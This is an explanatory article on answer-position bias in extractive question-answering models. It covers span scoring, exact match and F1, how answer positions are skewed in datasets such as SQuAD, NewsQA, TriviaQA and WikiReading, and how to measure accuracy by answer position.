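# Answer-position bias in reading-comprehension models: why answers late in long documents are missed

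## Extractive question answering and the problem of long input

In extractive question answering, also called reading comprehension, a system receives a question and a document and returns the positions in the document where the answer starts and ends. Lyu, Foster and Graham (2022), in *Extending the Scope of Out-of-Domain*, point to the task's role in larger systems, where one component searches a collection for likely documents and an extractive model, the "reader", finds the answer in them.

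Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) give a typical example in *SQuAD*. A paragraph about the weather defines precipitation as condensed water vapor that "falls under gravity". The question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is the single word "gravity". To answer it, a reader has to find the relevant part of the paragraph and work out that "under" marks a cause here, not a place.

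The *answer span* is the piece of text that forms the answer. The *answer position* is where that span starts, counted from the beginning of the document in characters, sentences or tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). The weather paragraph is short, and its answer comes in the first sentence. But people also want to ask questions about news articles and whole encyclopedia pages, and many extractive models accept only a few hundred tokens at a time. This limit is most likely to affect answers that come late in a long document.

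### From scores to a span

Most extractive models finish by scoring each token as a possible start or end of the answer. After processing the question and the passage, the network has a vector (a list of numbers) that represents each token in its context. Training BERT, a widely used model from Google, for this task adds only a start vector and an end vector. The model computes a token's start score as the dot product of the token's vector and the start vector, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). It computes the end score in the same way, using the end vector.

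A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If the start scores are $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the probability that the answer starts at token $i$ is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j}}$$

so every probability is positive and they all sum to 1. Take the four tokens "precipitation falls under gravity" and suppose that a half-trained model produces these scores:

| Token | Start score | Start probability | End score | End probability |
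|---|---|---|---|---|
| precipitation | 1 | 0.04 | 3 | 0.68 |
| falls | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.03 |
| under | 2 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.03 |
| gravity | 4 | 0.83 | 2 | 0.25 |

The most likely start is "gravity" and the most likely end is "precipitation". This pair has the largest product (0.83 × 0.68 = 0.57), but the selection rule excludes it because the span would end before it starts. The best valid span starts and ends at "gravity", with a score of 0.83 × 0.25 = 0.21. The span "under gravity" scores 0.11 × 0.25 = 0.03, so the model returns "gravity".

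BERT adds a span's start and end scores instead of multiplying the two probabilities. Within one passage, both methods rank spans the same way, because the softmax divides every span's product of exponentiated scores by the same two sums. For example, "gravity" gets 4 + 2 = 6 and "under gravity" gets 2 + 2 = 4, so "gravity" ranks higher under either method. When a document has to go through the model in several pieces, the two methods can disagree on how to rank spans from different pieces, because each piece has its own sums.

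A passage of 500 tokens has 125,250 valid spans, but a program does not have to score them all. Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016), in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*, find the best one in time proportional to the length of the text. Their method goes through the tokens once, keeps track of the best start so far, and pairs each possible end with it.

During training, the targets are the correct start and end positions, and the loss, which training reduces, is the sum of their negative log probabilities. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.83 − ln 0.25, or about 1.57, mostly due to the poor end prediction. The target is only the pair "token 4, token 4" and doesn't include the word "gravity". Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, attribute the design's popularity to its efficiency, because the model picks from $n$ positions instead of generating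 words from a large vocabulary. With this design, a model may learn where answers usually are as well as what they look like.

Some questions have no answer in the passage. BERT handles these by treating a special marker at the front of the input as the "no answer" span. The model returns a real span only if its score exceeds the marker's score by a margin that the developers choose on held-out data. The same method is useful for long documents, because most pieces of a long document don't contain the answer.

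### Exact match and F1

Rajpurkar and colleagues scored answers with two measures that became standard, and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". *Exact match* (EM) is the percentage of predictions that are identical to a reference answer. *F1* gives credit for partial overlap. It combines precision, the share of predicted words that occur in the reference answer, with recall, the share of reference words that occur in the prediction:

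$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model returns "monsoon trough". Rajpurkar and colleagues found this same mismatch between human annotators. Exact match is 0. The scoring ignores "the", which leaves four words in the reference answer. Both predicted words are among those four, so precision is 2/2 = 1, recall is 2/4 = 0.5, and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.67. If a question has several reference answers, the scoring uses the best match, and the dataset's score is the average over all questions.

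People also lose points when their answers start or end in slightly different places. On SQuAD's test set, one human's answers, scored against the others', reached 77.0% EM and 86.8% F1. On NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles, Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) measured human EM at only 46.5% and F1 at 69.4%. They attributed the low scores to pairs such as "1996" and "in 1996", and put the F1 of that pair at 0.5, though the formula above gives 0.67. Raw scores on the two datasets are therefore not comparable, and a small difference in EM alone may reflect only where the answers start and end. A model that misses a late answer will usually get zero on both measures.

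### Three readers and two ways of encoding position

Studies of answer position often use BiDAF, BERT and XLNet. BiDAF, from Seo and colleagues, is the oldest. It runs a recurrent network, which processes words one after another, over the text in both directions, and links question and passage with attention, a mechanism that weights each word by its relevance to another. BERT is a Transformer, a network in which every token attends to every other token at once. Its developers first train it to fill in masked words in Wikipedia and a corpus of books, then fine-tune it on questions, with the question and passage packed into one sequence. XLNet, from Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), is also a Transformer, but it first learns to predict the words of a text in a random order. When Ko and colleagues trained all three on SQuAD, BiDAF reached an F1 of 76.5% on the development set, BERT 88.6% and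 XLNet 89.2%.

Attention by itself does not represent word order, so a Transformer needs to get this information another way. BERT uses *absolute position embeddings*. It learns a vector for each of its 512 input slots and adds that vector to the vector of the token in the slot. The word "gravity" therefore enters the network as a different input in slot 20 than in slot 400. Lyu and colleagues suspect that this is one reason models become sensitive to answer position.

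To save computing time, Devlin and colleagues ran the first 90% of BERT's pretraining steps on sequences of 128 tokens and only the last 10% on sequences of 512. The vectors for positions 129 to 512 therefore got far less training than the earlier ones. This could leave the model weaker at those positions, although fine-tuning on questions may well make up for it.

XLNet uses *relative position encodings*, which it takes from the earlier model Transformer-XL. The distance between two words feeds into the attention score between them, and no slot has its own vector. *PUM at SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020) explains that the model learns how to score words $n$ places before or after the current one. Two words five places apart therefore get the same encoding anywhere in a document. This removes the most direct way a slot number could influence a prediction, but probably not every way, because the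 distance from a word to the question or to the edge of the input still indicates its location. In tests by Ko and colleagues, relative encodings weakened the bias toward familiar positions but did not remove it.

BiDAF has no position vectors at all. Its recurrent network gets word order from the order of reading.

### From a paragraph to a whole page

SQuAD is at the short end of the range of input lengths. Paid online workers wrote its 107,785 questions about single paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, and the paragraphs average about 120 words.

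NewsQA has 119,633 questions on 12,744 CNN articles. The question writers saw only each article's headline and summary points, and other workers then marked the answers in the full text. In the version that Lyu and colleagues used, the articles average about 500 words. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reports a mean of 856 tokens for article and question together, but that count uses GPT-2's tokenizer, so it only roughly indicates the input length for BERT.

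TriviaQA's documents are much longer. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected about 95,000 questions from trivia websites and gathered web pages and Wikipedia articles that contain the answers. In *Recurrent Chunking Mechanisms for Long-Text Machine Reading Comprehension*, Gong, Shen and colleagues (2020) counted an average of 2,622 BERT tokens per training document in the Wikipedia part. Nobody marked the answers by hand, so Joshi and colleagues used the first occurrence of the answer string as the span.

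Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues built Natural Questions from real Google search queries. They paired each query with a whole Wikipedia page, on which an annotator marked a long answer, typically a paragraph, and a short answer, if the page had them. In *A BERT Baseline for the Natural Questions*, Alberti, Lee and Collins (2019) give the length of these pages as one reason they expected the dataset to be harder than SQuAD.

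### The input limit

The *input limit* is the largest number of tokens that a model can read at once. For BERT it is 512. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (2019) states in its description of a BERT baseline that the question counts toward this limit. A 14-token question and three marker tokens leave 495 tokens for the document, which is enough for a SQuAD paragraph but less than a fifth of an average TriviaQA Wikipedia document.

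The limit has two causes. BERT has no position vector for a 513th token, and attention compares every token with every other, so computation grows with the square of the length. An input of 512 tokens makes about 262,000 pairs, while 2,622 tokens make about 6.9 million, some 26 times as many. Relative position encodings remove the first cause but not the second, and Yang and colleagues also pretrained XLNet, which uses them, on sequences of 512 tokens. BiDAF has no such fixed limit, but Joshi and colleagues found that it did not scale to long documents and cut theirs to the first 800 words.

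Developers can get around the limit in four ways. They can truncate the document, keeping only as much of the beginning as fits. They can slide a window over it, so that the model reads overlapping pieces one at a time, each starting a fixed step (the *stride*) after the last, and then take the highest-scoring span as the answer. They can use a method that needs less computation to select the passages that probably contain the answer, and give only those to the model. Or they can use a model with a longer input limit and feed it the whole document in one pass.

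Length can also reduce accuracy regardless of where the answer appears. Trischler and colleagues tested a very simple method that scores each sentence by the summed rarity of the words it shares with the question, then picks the highest-scoring sentence. It found the sentence with the answer 79.4% of the time on SQuAD and 35.4% of the time on NewsQA. To see how much of this gap was due to length, they joined neighboring SQuAD paragraphs into longer texts. Accuracy fell but stayed well above the NewsQA figure. Position can't explain that fall because the method ignores where a sentence appears. A longer text contains more sentences that might outscore the right one. Very late answers occur only in long documents, so anyone who compares early answers with late ones can easily mistake an effect of length for an effect of position.

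Does accuracy fall when the answer appears late in a long document? If so, is the cause the model itself, its training data, or the steps that select which parts of the document the model receives?

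## Where answers lie in the standard datasets

An extractive model can learn only from the answer positions in its training data. In the standard datasets, many answers appear early, though how many depends on the dataset and the counting method.

### SQuAD

Ko and colleagues counted which sentence of the paragraph holds each SQuAD answer. In the training set it is the first sentence for 28,263 of 87,599 questions, and in the development set for 3,637 of 10,570, or about a third in both. The training counts then fall with each sentence (they add up to 187 fewer than the total):

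| Sentence with the answer | Training questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 28,263 | 32.3% |
| Second | 20,593 | 23.5% |
| Third | 15,567 | 17.8% |
| Fourth | 10,379 | 11.8% |
| Fifth or later | 12,610 | 14.4% |

Part of the apparent preference for early sentences comes from differences in paragraph length. Every paragraph has a first sentence, but only some have a sixth. If half the paragraphs have three sentences, the other half have six, and answers fall evenly within each, the first sentence gets 25% of all answers and the fourth only 8%, even though nobody favored the opening.

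Dividing the answer position by the length of the passage removes this effect and gives a *fractional position*, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Hofstätter, Lipani and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking*, plotted fractional positions for SQuAD 2.0, a later version with unanswerable questions added, and found them nearly even, with a slight skew. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) describes the same dataset as having a long tail, with most answers near the beginning. The two descriptions are compatible because the second counts from the start of the passage, and few passages are long enough to have an answer 400 words in. They range from 20 to 653 words, with a mean of 117.

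In *NCTB-QA* (2026), a set of questions on Bangla educational texts, a quarter of the answers begin within the first 240 characters, and some begin as late as character 3,968. We would need the length of each passage to know whether answers tend to come near the start.

SQuAD's answers are spread fairly evenly, probably because of how Rajpurkar and colleagues collected the questions. Each worker saw one paragraph at a time and had about four minutes to write up to five questions on it, and five questions are hard to get from the opening sentence alone.

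### TriviaQA and WikiReading

Answers are distributed differently in whole articles. Geva and Berant (2018), in *Learning to Search in Long Documents Using Document Structure*, located the first occurrence of the answer string in each of TriviaQA's Wikipedia articles. In 60% of question-document pairs, it was in the preface, the summary above the first section heading. They also numbered each article's title, headings and paragraphs, which they called nodes, in reading order from 0 at the title. The median first occurrence was at node 3, in articles that average more than 300 nodes.

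WikiReading is even more skewed. Hewlett, Lacoste and colleagues (2016) built its 18.58 million examples automatically from Wikipedia and Wikidata, a database that stores facts as properties with values, such as a person's date of birth. Given an article and the name of a property, a model has to produce the value. Nobody marked where the value appears, and in more than half of the examples the article doesn't contain the exact string.

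In *Coarse-to-Fine Question Answering for Long Documents*, Choi, Polosukhin and colleagues (2017) measured how often the first match for the answer falls in the opening sentence in WikiReading, a subset of it they called WikiReading Long, and WikiSuggest. They built WikiSuggest from Google's suggested searches and the Wikipedia pages that Google took its short answers from.

| Dataset | Average tokens per document | Examples where the answer string occurs | Average matches per document | First match in first sentence, where the string occurs |
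|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiReading | 569 | 47.1% | 1.22 | 75.1% |
| WikiReading Long | 1,201 | 50.4% | 2.18 | 31.3% |
| WikiSuggest | 5,962 | 100% | 13.95 | 33.6% |

The drop from 75.1% to 31.3% comes from how Choi and colleagues selected the data. They removed documents with fewer than ten sentences and kept only the properties on which the best model from Hewlett and colleagues had scored below 60%. That model read only the first 300 words of each article, so the filter favored properties that can't be determined from the opening. The filter removed gender, given name and "instance of" (the kind of thing the article describes), which together make up 33% of WikiReading. Much of the original skew therefore seems to come from short articles and from facts that encyclopedia articles nearly always give in their first line.

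### Why answers come early

Writers tend to put important facts first. *A Study on Efficiency, Accuracy and Document Structure for Answer Sentence Selection* (2020) examines systems that pick out the sentence containing the answer. On datasets built from whole documents, always choosing the first sentence was right about 46% of the time. The paper attributes this to encyclopedia articles summarizing their topic at the top.

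Hofstätter, Zlabinger and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Grained Relevance Annotations for Multi-Task Document Ranking and Question Answering*, cut 1,990 web documents into snippets of about 120 to 130 words and showed them in random order to 87 students, who judged how well each one answered a search query. This is better evidence because the students had no way to favor the top of a document. Snippets from the beginning were still relevant more often, but the skew was moderate, and a sizeable amount of relevant text came later.

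Annotators may also add to the skew by reading from the top and stopping early. Hofstätter and colleagues suspected this was why answers come so early in MS MARCO, a dataset of search queries whose annotators worked through lists of passages. To test the idea, they had students mark text in snippets, and swapped the two halves of a snippet half of the time. The students showed no preference for whichever half came first. They did mark slightly less text at both edges of the snippet, which the researchers attributed to missing context. The experiment suggests that students who judge one snippet at a time don't favor its beginning, but it didn't test annotators who work through a list.

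The third cause is the labeling method, called *distant supervision*. A program finds the known answer string in a document and treats the match as if a person had marked it. Joshi and colleagues use the first match in TriviaQA, and Ko and colleagues did the same when they trained models on Natural Questions. If an answer string occurs $k$ times, at places scattered evenly and independently over the document, the expected fractional position of the first occurrence is

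$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

If the occurrences of an answer string were placed at random in a document, the first would be halfway through on average when there is only one, and 7% of the way through when there are 14, which is about the average in WikiSuggest. Real mentions tend to cluster, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that a label placed on the first occurrence will usually be near the top even when the sentence that answers the question is in the middle.

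Such a label can point to the wrong passage. In one of Geva and Berant's examples, the question is how many legs a ladybird has, and the document is the article on insects. The answer string occurs in 14 nodes, first in a paragraph on the origin of the word "insect", but the useful passage, on the insect body, is at node 51. In a similar example from Joshi and colleagues, the question asks which 1961 film a wartime campaign in the Aegean inspired. A sentence that merely introduces *The Guns of Navarone* as a 1961 war film contains the answer but doesn't support it. When they checked by hand, the documents held enough evidence for 79.7% of the Wikipedia questions and 75.4% of the web questions, so the first match can't be the right span more often than that.

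When the answer string was missing from a document, Choi and colleagues labeled the first sentence as the correct one. The string was missing in about half of the WikiReading Long examples, and in nearly a third of the rest, its first match was in the first sentence. Roughly two thirds of the training labels were therefore the first sentence, even though the dataset's builders had filtered it to spread answers out.

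### An agent that learned to stop at the top

Geva and Berant wanted to know whether a program could find answers in a long article while reading only a small part of it, as a person does by using headings. TriviaQA was too easy for this because a program that always stopped in the first paragraph would do well, so they removed the preface from every article and called the result TriviaQA-NoP.

Only 2.8% of questions lost every occurrence of the answer string when the prefaces were removed. In a hand-checked sample of 278 questions, the share that the documents could answer fell from 86.7% to 83.8%. Most facts in a preface appear again in the body, so a label on the early mention is often legitimate, but the full dataset does little to train a model to find the later one. Removing the prefaces moved the median first occurrence of the answer from node 3 to node 14, which is still very early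 in articles of this size.

The program, which they called an agent, starts at the title and moves through the article as through a tree, down into a section or across to the next one. At each node it sees only the first 20 tokens, along with the headings above. It can also run a reading-comprehension model on the current paragraph, or stop. When it stops, it earns a reward of 2 if the node contains the answer, and otherwise

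$$r = 1 - \frac{|n(u) - n(u^*)|}{\max_u n(u)}$$

Here $n(u)$ is the number of the node where it stopped, $n(u^*)$ is the number of the nearest node with the answer, and the denominator is the highest node number in the article. The penalty is 0.02 for each move and 0.06 for each run of the reading model.

The first version of the agent used a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method that learns from the agent's past moves how much reward to expect from each action. Every training run began at the title. Because many answers were close by, the agent soon learned that stopping early was rewarded, and it stopped exploring. Its stopping points were even nearer the top than the answers' first occurrences in the data. The reward formula probably contributed. In an article with nodes numbered up to 300 and the answer at node 14, stopping at node 2 misses the answer but still earns a reward of 0.96.

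Their second version, DocQN, changed only the training. Instead of always walking down from the title, the agent also practiced from nodes sampled across the article. Half of these nodes came from anywhere in the tree, and half were one to three random moves away from a paragraph with the answer. Any node could serve as a starting point because the agent keeps no record of its path. At first all of its practice came from sampled nodes, and by the end about half did.

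The methods are compared on the development set by navigation accuracy, the share of question-document pairs for which a method returned text containing the answer.

| Method | Navigation accuracy | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Random node | 13.4% | – |
| DQN agent | 27.2% | 21.7% |
| DocQN agent | 30.4% | 23.6% |
| Word-overlap search over the whole article | 32.4% | 21.4% |
| DocQN and search, answers combined | – | 28.4% |
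| Reading model on the first 800 tokens | – | 32.5% |

Geva and Berant also broke navigation accuracy down by the depth of the answer's first occurrence. The DQN agent was more accurate when the answer was at the top of the article, and DocQN was more accurate when it was further down, so DocQN's sampling had its intended effect but reduced accuracy on early answers. DocQN took about twice as many steps (an average of 15.2 against 7.7) and read 6.2% of the text instead of 3.4%. The accuracy of the word-overlap search varied less with depth. The most accurate combination of DocQN and the search reached 35.0% navigation accuracy. It used DocQN's choice only when DocQN had stopped at node 5 or earlier and the search result otherwise, which suggests that even DocQN was mainly useful near the top.

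Running the reading model on the first 800 tokens of each article, with no navigation, beat all of these methods. It scored 32.5% exact match on the development set and 28.1% on the test set, where the best combination reached 25.4%. Geva and Berant conclude that the bias toward the beginning is still strong after removing the prefaces. That is probably right, but the experiment can't separate this bias from two other advantages of the baseline. The reading model received about 800 tokens, against roughly 160 after DocQN's navigation, and it had been trained on the first 400 tokens of each article.

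### What a skewed test set hides

Rajpurkar and colleagues assigned SQuAD's articles to training, development and test sets at random. Joshi and colleagues split TriviaQA's questions at random, and Hewlett and colleagues did the same with WikiReading's examples. This is good practice, but it means that the test set has the same skew as the training set. If a share $p$ of the test answers are early, the overall accuracy is

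$$A = p \, A_{\text{early}} + (1-p) \, A_{\text{late}}$$

With $p = 0.6$, the preface share in TriviaQA, a hypothetical reader that gets 70% of early answers and 20% of late ones scores 50% overall. So does a reader that gets 50% of both. The overall score can't distinguish them, but on a test set with only 20% early answers, the first would score 30% and the second would still score 50%.

On WikiReading, Choi and colleagues tested a baseline that read only the first sentence of each article. It scored 71.0%, nearly matching the best result that Hewlett and colleagues had published, 71.8%. A model that read the first 300 tokens scored 75.6%. On WikiReading Long, the first-sentence baseline scored 26.7% and the 300-token model 40.1%. Both scores fell partly because the filter used to create WikiReading Long had removed the easy properties, but the gap between them grew from 4.6 points to 13.4.

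Opinions differ on whether using position counts as cheating. Rajpurkar and colleagues gave their first baseline features that counted the words on either side of a candidate answer, partly so that it would favor common positions. Removing those features lowered F1 only from 51.0% to 50.5%, so the baseline gained little from them on SQuAD. For trivia questions about Wikipedia, it is sensible for a model to favor the opening section of an article. Ko and colleagues object that there is no guarantee that the documents a model is used on will have the same distribution as its test set. Hofstätter and colleagues found relevant text late in web pages, which supports this objection.

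The 2021 study by Hofstätter and colleagues tested whether models that rank passages by relevance depend on the answer's position. They cut each test passage at a random word and swapped the two parts, so that the answer could be anywhere. Models trained on SQuAD scored almost the same as before, while those trained on MS MARCO, where answers tend to come early, lost a substantial part of their score.

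## Measuring accuracy by answer position

Researchers group test questions by where their answers appear in the document and score each group separately, because one overall score doesn't show whether accuracy varies with position. They have to choose a unit of position, a rule for answers that occur more than once, and a set of bins, and each choice can change the size of the measured gap.

### Choosing a unit of position

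Researchers give the answer's position in characters, tokens or sentences, or as a fraction of the document's length. Character counts are the same for every model, so Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, used them to group documents by length when comparing eight models of different types.

Token counts vary with the tokenizer, but the input limit is measured in tokens. Even in tokens, the cutoff varies by question. Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, tested a model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text and reads at most 512 tokens, including the question and answer options. Their five questions left room for between 444 and 485 tokens of text, so the model could read token 460 of the text for some questions but not others.

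Khan and T point out that absolute and fractional positions serve different purposes. Measuring accuracy by absolute position, in tokens, shows where a model stops reading. Measuring it by fractional position shows whether the model handles the beginning, middle or end of a document best, which is useful when document lengths are unpredictable. The two measures can give different results. In *NovelQA* (2024), a set of questions about whole novels, language models were less accurate when the evidence (the text that supports the answer) came after the first 100,000 tokens, yet accuracy looked roughly constant by fractional position. A single fractional bin mixes evidence from both sides of that threshold, since the halfway point is token 40,000 in an 80,000-token novel and token 150,000 in a 300,000-token novel.

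### Answers that occur more than once

If a person marked the answer in the text, the tester can use that mark as the answer's position. If the dataset supplies only the answer string, testers usually take the first match, which moves many labels toward the top of the document. Keeping only the questions whose answer string occurs once removes the ambiguity, but it probably favors rare names and exact figures over names that an article repeats.

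Researchers can also check which occurrence of the answer matters. Yu and colleagues divided each Wikipedia article into three equal segments and had a language model write a question about one of them. Three other models scored how relevant each segment was to the question. Yu and colleagues kept the question only if all three models scored the intended segment at least 0.3 higher than both others. In *PosIR*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deleted the supposed answer passage and kept the question only if the document's relevance score then fell. Deletion can also lower the score by making the text less coherent, so they added a second check by a language model that judges meaning.

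Scoring can also understate position bias, because exact match and F1 compare strings and ignore where the reader found them. In Geva and Berant's ladybird example, a reader that sees only the top of the article can return the right string and get full credit, though the useful passage comes much later. If the tester has classed this question as a late answer, the late score goes up and the position gap looks smaller than it is. Testers can check for this simply by counting the late questions whose answer string also occurs early, and scoring the late bin with and without them.

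### Choosing bins

Equal-width bins, such as one per 100 tokens, are easy to read, but in most datasets the late ones are nearly empty. Quantile bins hold equal numbers of questions, so every score is about equally precise, but the last bin can cover a very wide range. The simplest quantile binning is a median split, with half the questions in each bin. In NewsQA, half the answers start within the first 358 characters, and the rest start at character 1,230 on average.

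A wide last bin can hide a sharp drop in accuracy among the latest answers. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right at every position except the latest tenth of the answers, where it gets none. A median split gives 70% for the earlier half and 56% for the later half, a gap of 14 points. With ten quantile bins, the last bin would be at 0%. If the model has an input limit, it makes sense to put a bin edge there. The tester should also fix the edges before looking at the scores, since moving them afterwards makes it easy to mistake noise for a gap.

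Each bin's score needs an interval that reflects how many questions it contains. For exact match, where every question is right or wrong, Khan and T use the Wilson interval. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ questions is right, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

In one bin, the model answered 15 of 36 questions correctly (41.7%), with a 95% confidence interval of 27.1% to 57.8%. Thirty-six questions are too few to reliably detect a 10-point gap in accuracy.

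F1 can take any value between 0 and 1 for each question, so this formula doesn't apply. The usual method is the *bootstrap*, which draws a new sample of the same size from the test questions, with replacement, computes the score again, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these scores is the 95% confidence interval. SQuAD has several questions on each paragraph, and a difficult paragraph may make all of them harder, so it's safer to draw whole paragraphs than single questions.

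### Two readers with the same score

Take a test set of 1,000 questions, 700 with early answers and 300 with late ones, and two readers that both score 71%.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Early answers (700 questions) | 80% | 74% |
| Late answers (300 questions) | 50% | 64% |
| Overall score | 71% | 71% |
| Equal-weight average of the two bins | 65% | 69% |
| Late minus early | −30 points | −10 points |

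The overall score is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71 for A and 0.7 × 74 + 0.3 × 64 = 71 for B. They tie only because 70% of the answers are early. The equal-weight average is the score each would get if half the answers were late.

With these numbers of questions, the 95% interval for A's gap runs from about −36 to −24 points and for B's from about −16 to −4, so both readers are worse on late answers. With only 30 late questions, B's interval would be about −27 to +7, too wide to show whether B has a gap.

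The early and late questions are different, so they are not paired in this design. Both models answered the same questions, however, so Khan and T compare the models with McNemar's test, which considers only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

### Measures of the gap

Researchers combine the bin scores into one number in several ways. The table shows the common measures for readers A and B and for a third reader, C, which scores 80% when the answer is at the start of the input, 60% in the middle and 75% at the end.

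| Measure | Definition | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late minus early | last bin − first bin | −30 | −10 | −5 |
| Maximum minus minimum | best bin − worst bin | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Primacy | start − middle | – | – | 20 |
| Recency | end − middle | – | – | 15 |
| Performance ratio | last bin ÷ first bin | 0.625 | 0.865 | 0.938 |
| Position Sensitivity Index | 1 − worst bin ÷ best bin | 0.375 | 0.135 | 0.250 |

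Subtracting early accuracy from late accuracy makes C look like the best of the three because it leaves out the middle, where C loses 20 points. *Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) describes position curves using primacy and recency, which measure the advantages of the start and the end separately. Calculating them requires accuracy at three or more positions.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures position bias as the highest accuracy at any position minus the lowest. This gap captures a drop anywhere in the document, but it is never negative, and noise inflates it. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% at every position, and each position bin holds 100 questions. The measured gap between the best and worst bins will average about 5 points with two bins and about 17 points with 20. Li and colleagues tested 500 questions per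 language at five positions. Some of their reported gaps for larger models are only 2 or 3 points, which are hard to distinguish from zero without confidence intervals.

The ratio of late-answer accuracy to early-answer accuracy doesn't show how many correct answers a model loses. A model that falls from 80% to 40% and one that falls from 20% to 10% both have a ratio of 0.5, but the first loses 40 questions in a hundred and the second loses 10. Ratios also understate the gap when part of the score doesn't come from reading. If lucky guesses add 25 points in every bin, a model that drops from 75% to 50% has a ratio of 0.67, although the part of its score that comes from reading has halved.

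Zeng and colleagues similarly found that some document-retrieval models had a lower Position Sensitivity Index on longer documents than on shorter ones. They think these models did so badly on the longest documents, wherever the answer was, that its position no longer made much difference. For this reason, Yu and colleagues report the index together with the average score.

### Median splits of SQuAD and NewsQA

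Lyu and colleagues tested whether a model's position gap depends on the answers it saw in training. They split the SQuAD and NewsQA training questions into front and back halves at the median answer position, measuring position separately in characters, words and sentences.

| | Median in characters | Median in words | Median sentence (from 0) | Mean character position, front half | Mean character position, back half |
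|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 262 | 46 | 1 | 116 | 524 |
| NewsQA | 358 | 67 | 2 | 145 | 1,230 |

These medians apply to the whole dataset, not to each document, so an answer at character 250 of a 260-character paragraph counts as a front answer even though it comes near the end.

Lyu and colleagues drew training sets from each half, with 500 questions, then 1,000, and so on up to 25,000, and fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT on each set. Each copy read up to 384 tokens at a time, with a stride of 128. The researchers also split the test questions into front and back parts and tested every model on both. For each part and training size, they divided the front-trained model's score by the back-trained model's. If the position of answers in the training data made no difference, the ratio would be about 1 on both parts.

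The front-trained models did much better than the back-trained ones on front answers and much worse on back answers. This happened with both datasets and all three units, for both EM and F1. Lyu and colleagues plotted the ratios as curves without a table of the scores, so the exact size of the effect is hard to determine.

The effect was weaker when position was measured in sentences than in characters or words. Part of the reason may be that sentence numbers are whole numbers, so splitting by sentence can't divide the data evenly. Ko and colleagues found that 56% of SQuAD's training answers are in the first two sentences. The halves of a sentence split also overlap in word position, because an answer in one paragraph's short third sentence can start earlier than an answer in another paragraph's long second sentence.

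Dividing one model's score by the other's accounts for question difficulty better than comparing a single model's early and late scores, because both models answer the same test questions. If the back questions are harder, they are harder for both. The division doesn't cancel differences between the two training halves, and in NewsQA the halves differ in more than position.

### How question type and length distort the gap

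Lyu and colleagues trained a classifier to sort the questions into five types, and then measured where the answers to each type start.

| Question type | SQuAD: mean answer position (characters) | NewsQA: mean answer position (characters) | NewsQA: share of front half | NewsQA: share of back half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and groups | 318 | 532 | 37.2% | 23.0% |
| Places | 309 | 566 | 13.1% | 9.7% |
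| Other things (events, products, animals) | 318 | 751 | 15.6% | 18.4% |
| Numbers and dates | 316 | 764 | 15.6% | 22.1% |
| Descriptions and reasons | 343 | 844 | 18.5% | 26.8% |

In SQuAD, the answers to all five types of question start at about the same place. In NewsQA, answers to questions about people start at character 532 on average, and answers to descriptive questions start at character 844. This is probably because a news story names the people involved early and explains the causes later.

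Differences in the mix of question types can produce an accuracy gap on their own. Suppose a model's accuracy on each type of question doesn't depend on answer position, and it correctly answers 75% of questions about people, 35% of descriptive questions and 60% of the rest. With the shares in the table, it would score 61.0% on the front half and 56.7% on the back half. Anyone who looked only at those two scores would wrongly conclude that the model is worse at finding late answers.

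Differences in question difficulty can hide the effect of answer position. Suppose a model gets 80% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones right when the answer is early, and scores 10 percentage points lower on both kinds when it is late. If 20% of the early-answer questions and 60% of the late-answer questions are easy, the model's overall accuracy is 60% in both groups.

Question type is also a problem for the training side of Lyu and colleagues' experiment. In a separate test, they found that a model learns to answer one type of question mostly from examples of that type, especially for questions about people and numbers. They also found that models trained on short answers do badly on long ones, and NewsQA's answers average 3.3 words in the front half and 4.7 in the back. A front-trained NewsQA model may therefore do badly on the back half partly because it has seen fewer questions about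 numbers and fewer long answers. The same pattern appeared in SQuAD, where the shares of the five question types differ by less than 1.5 points between the halves and the average answer length differs by 0.2 words. SQuAD therefore gives better evidence that the training positions themselves matter.

Very late answers occur only in long documents, so an effect of document length can also be mistaken for an effect of position. *Can't Remember Details in Long Documents?* (2024) separates the two by placing answers to Natural Questions queries at fixed points in documents of four lengths and scoring a language model's responses.

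| Document length | Score, answer at the start | Score, answer at token 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 60 | 68 |
| 20,000 tokens | 60 | 56 |
| 40,000 tokens | 60 | 50 |
| 80,000 tokens | 56 | 36 |

The score for an answer at token 10,000 fell from 68 to 36 as the document grew. Token 10,000 is the end of the shortest document and an eighth of the way into the longest. Each score comes from a small group of questions, so the individual figures are rough, but a 32-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

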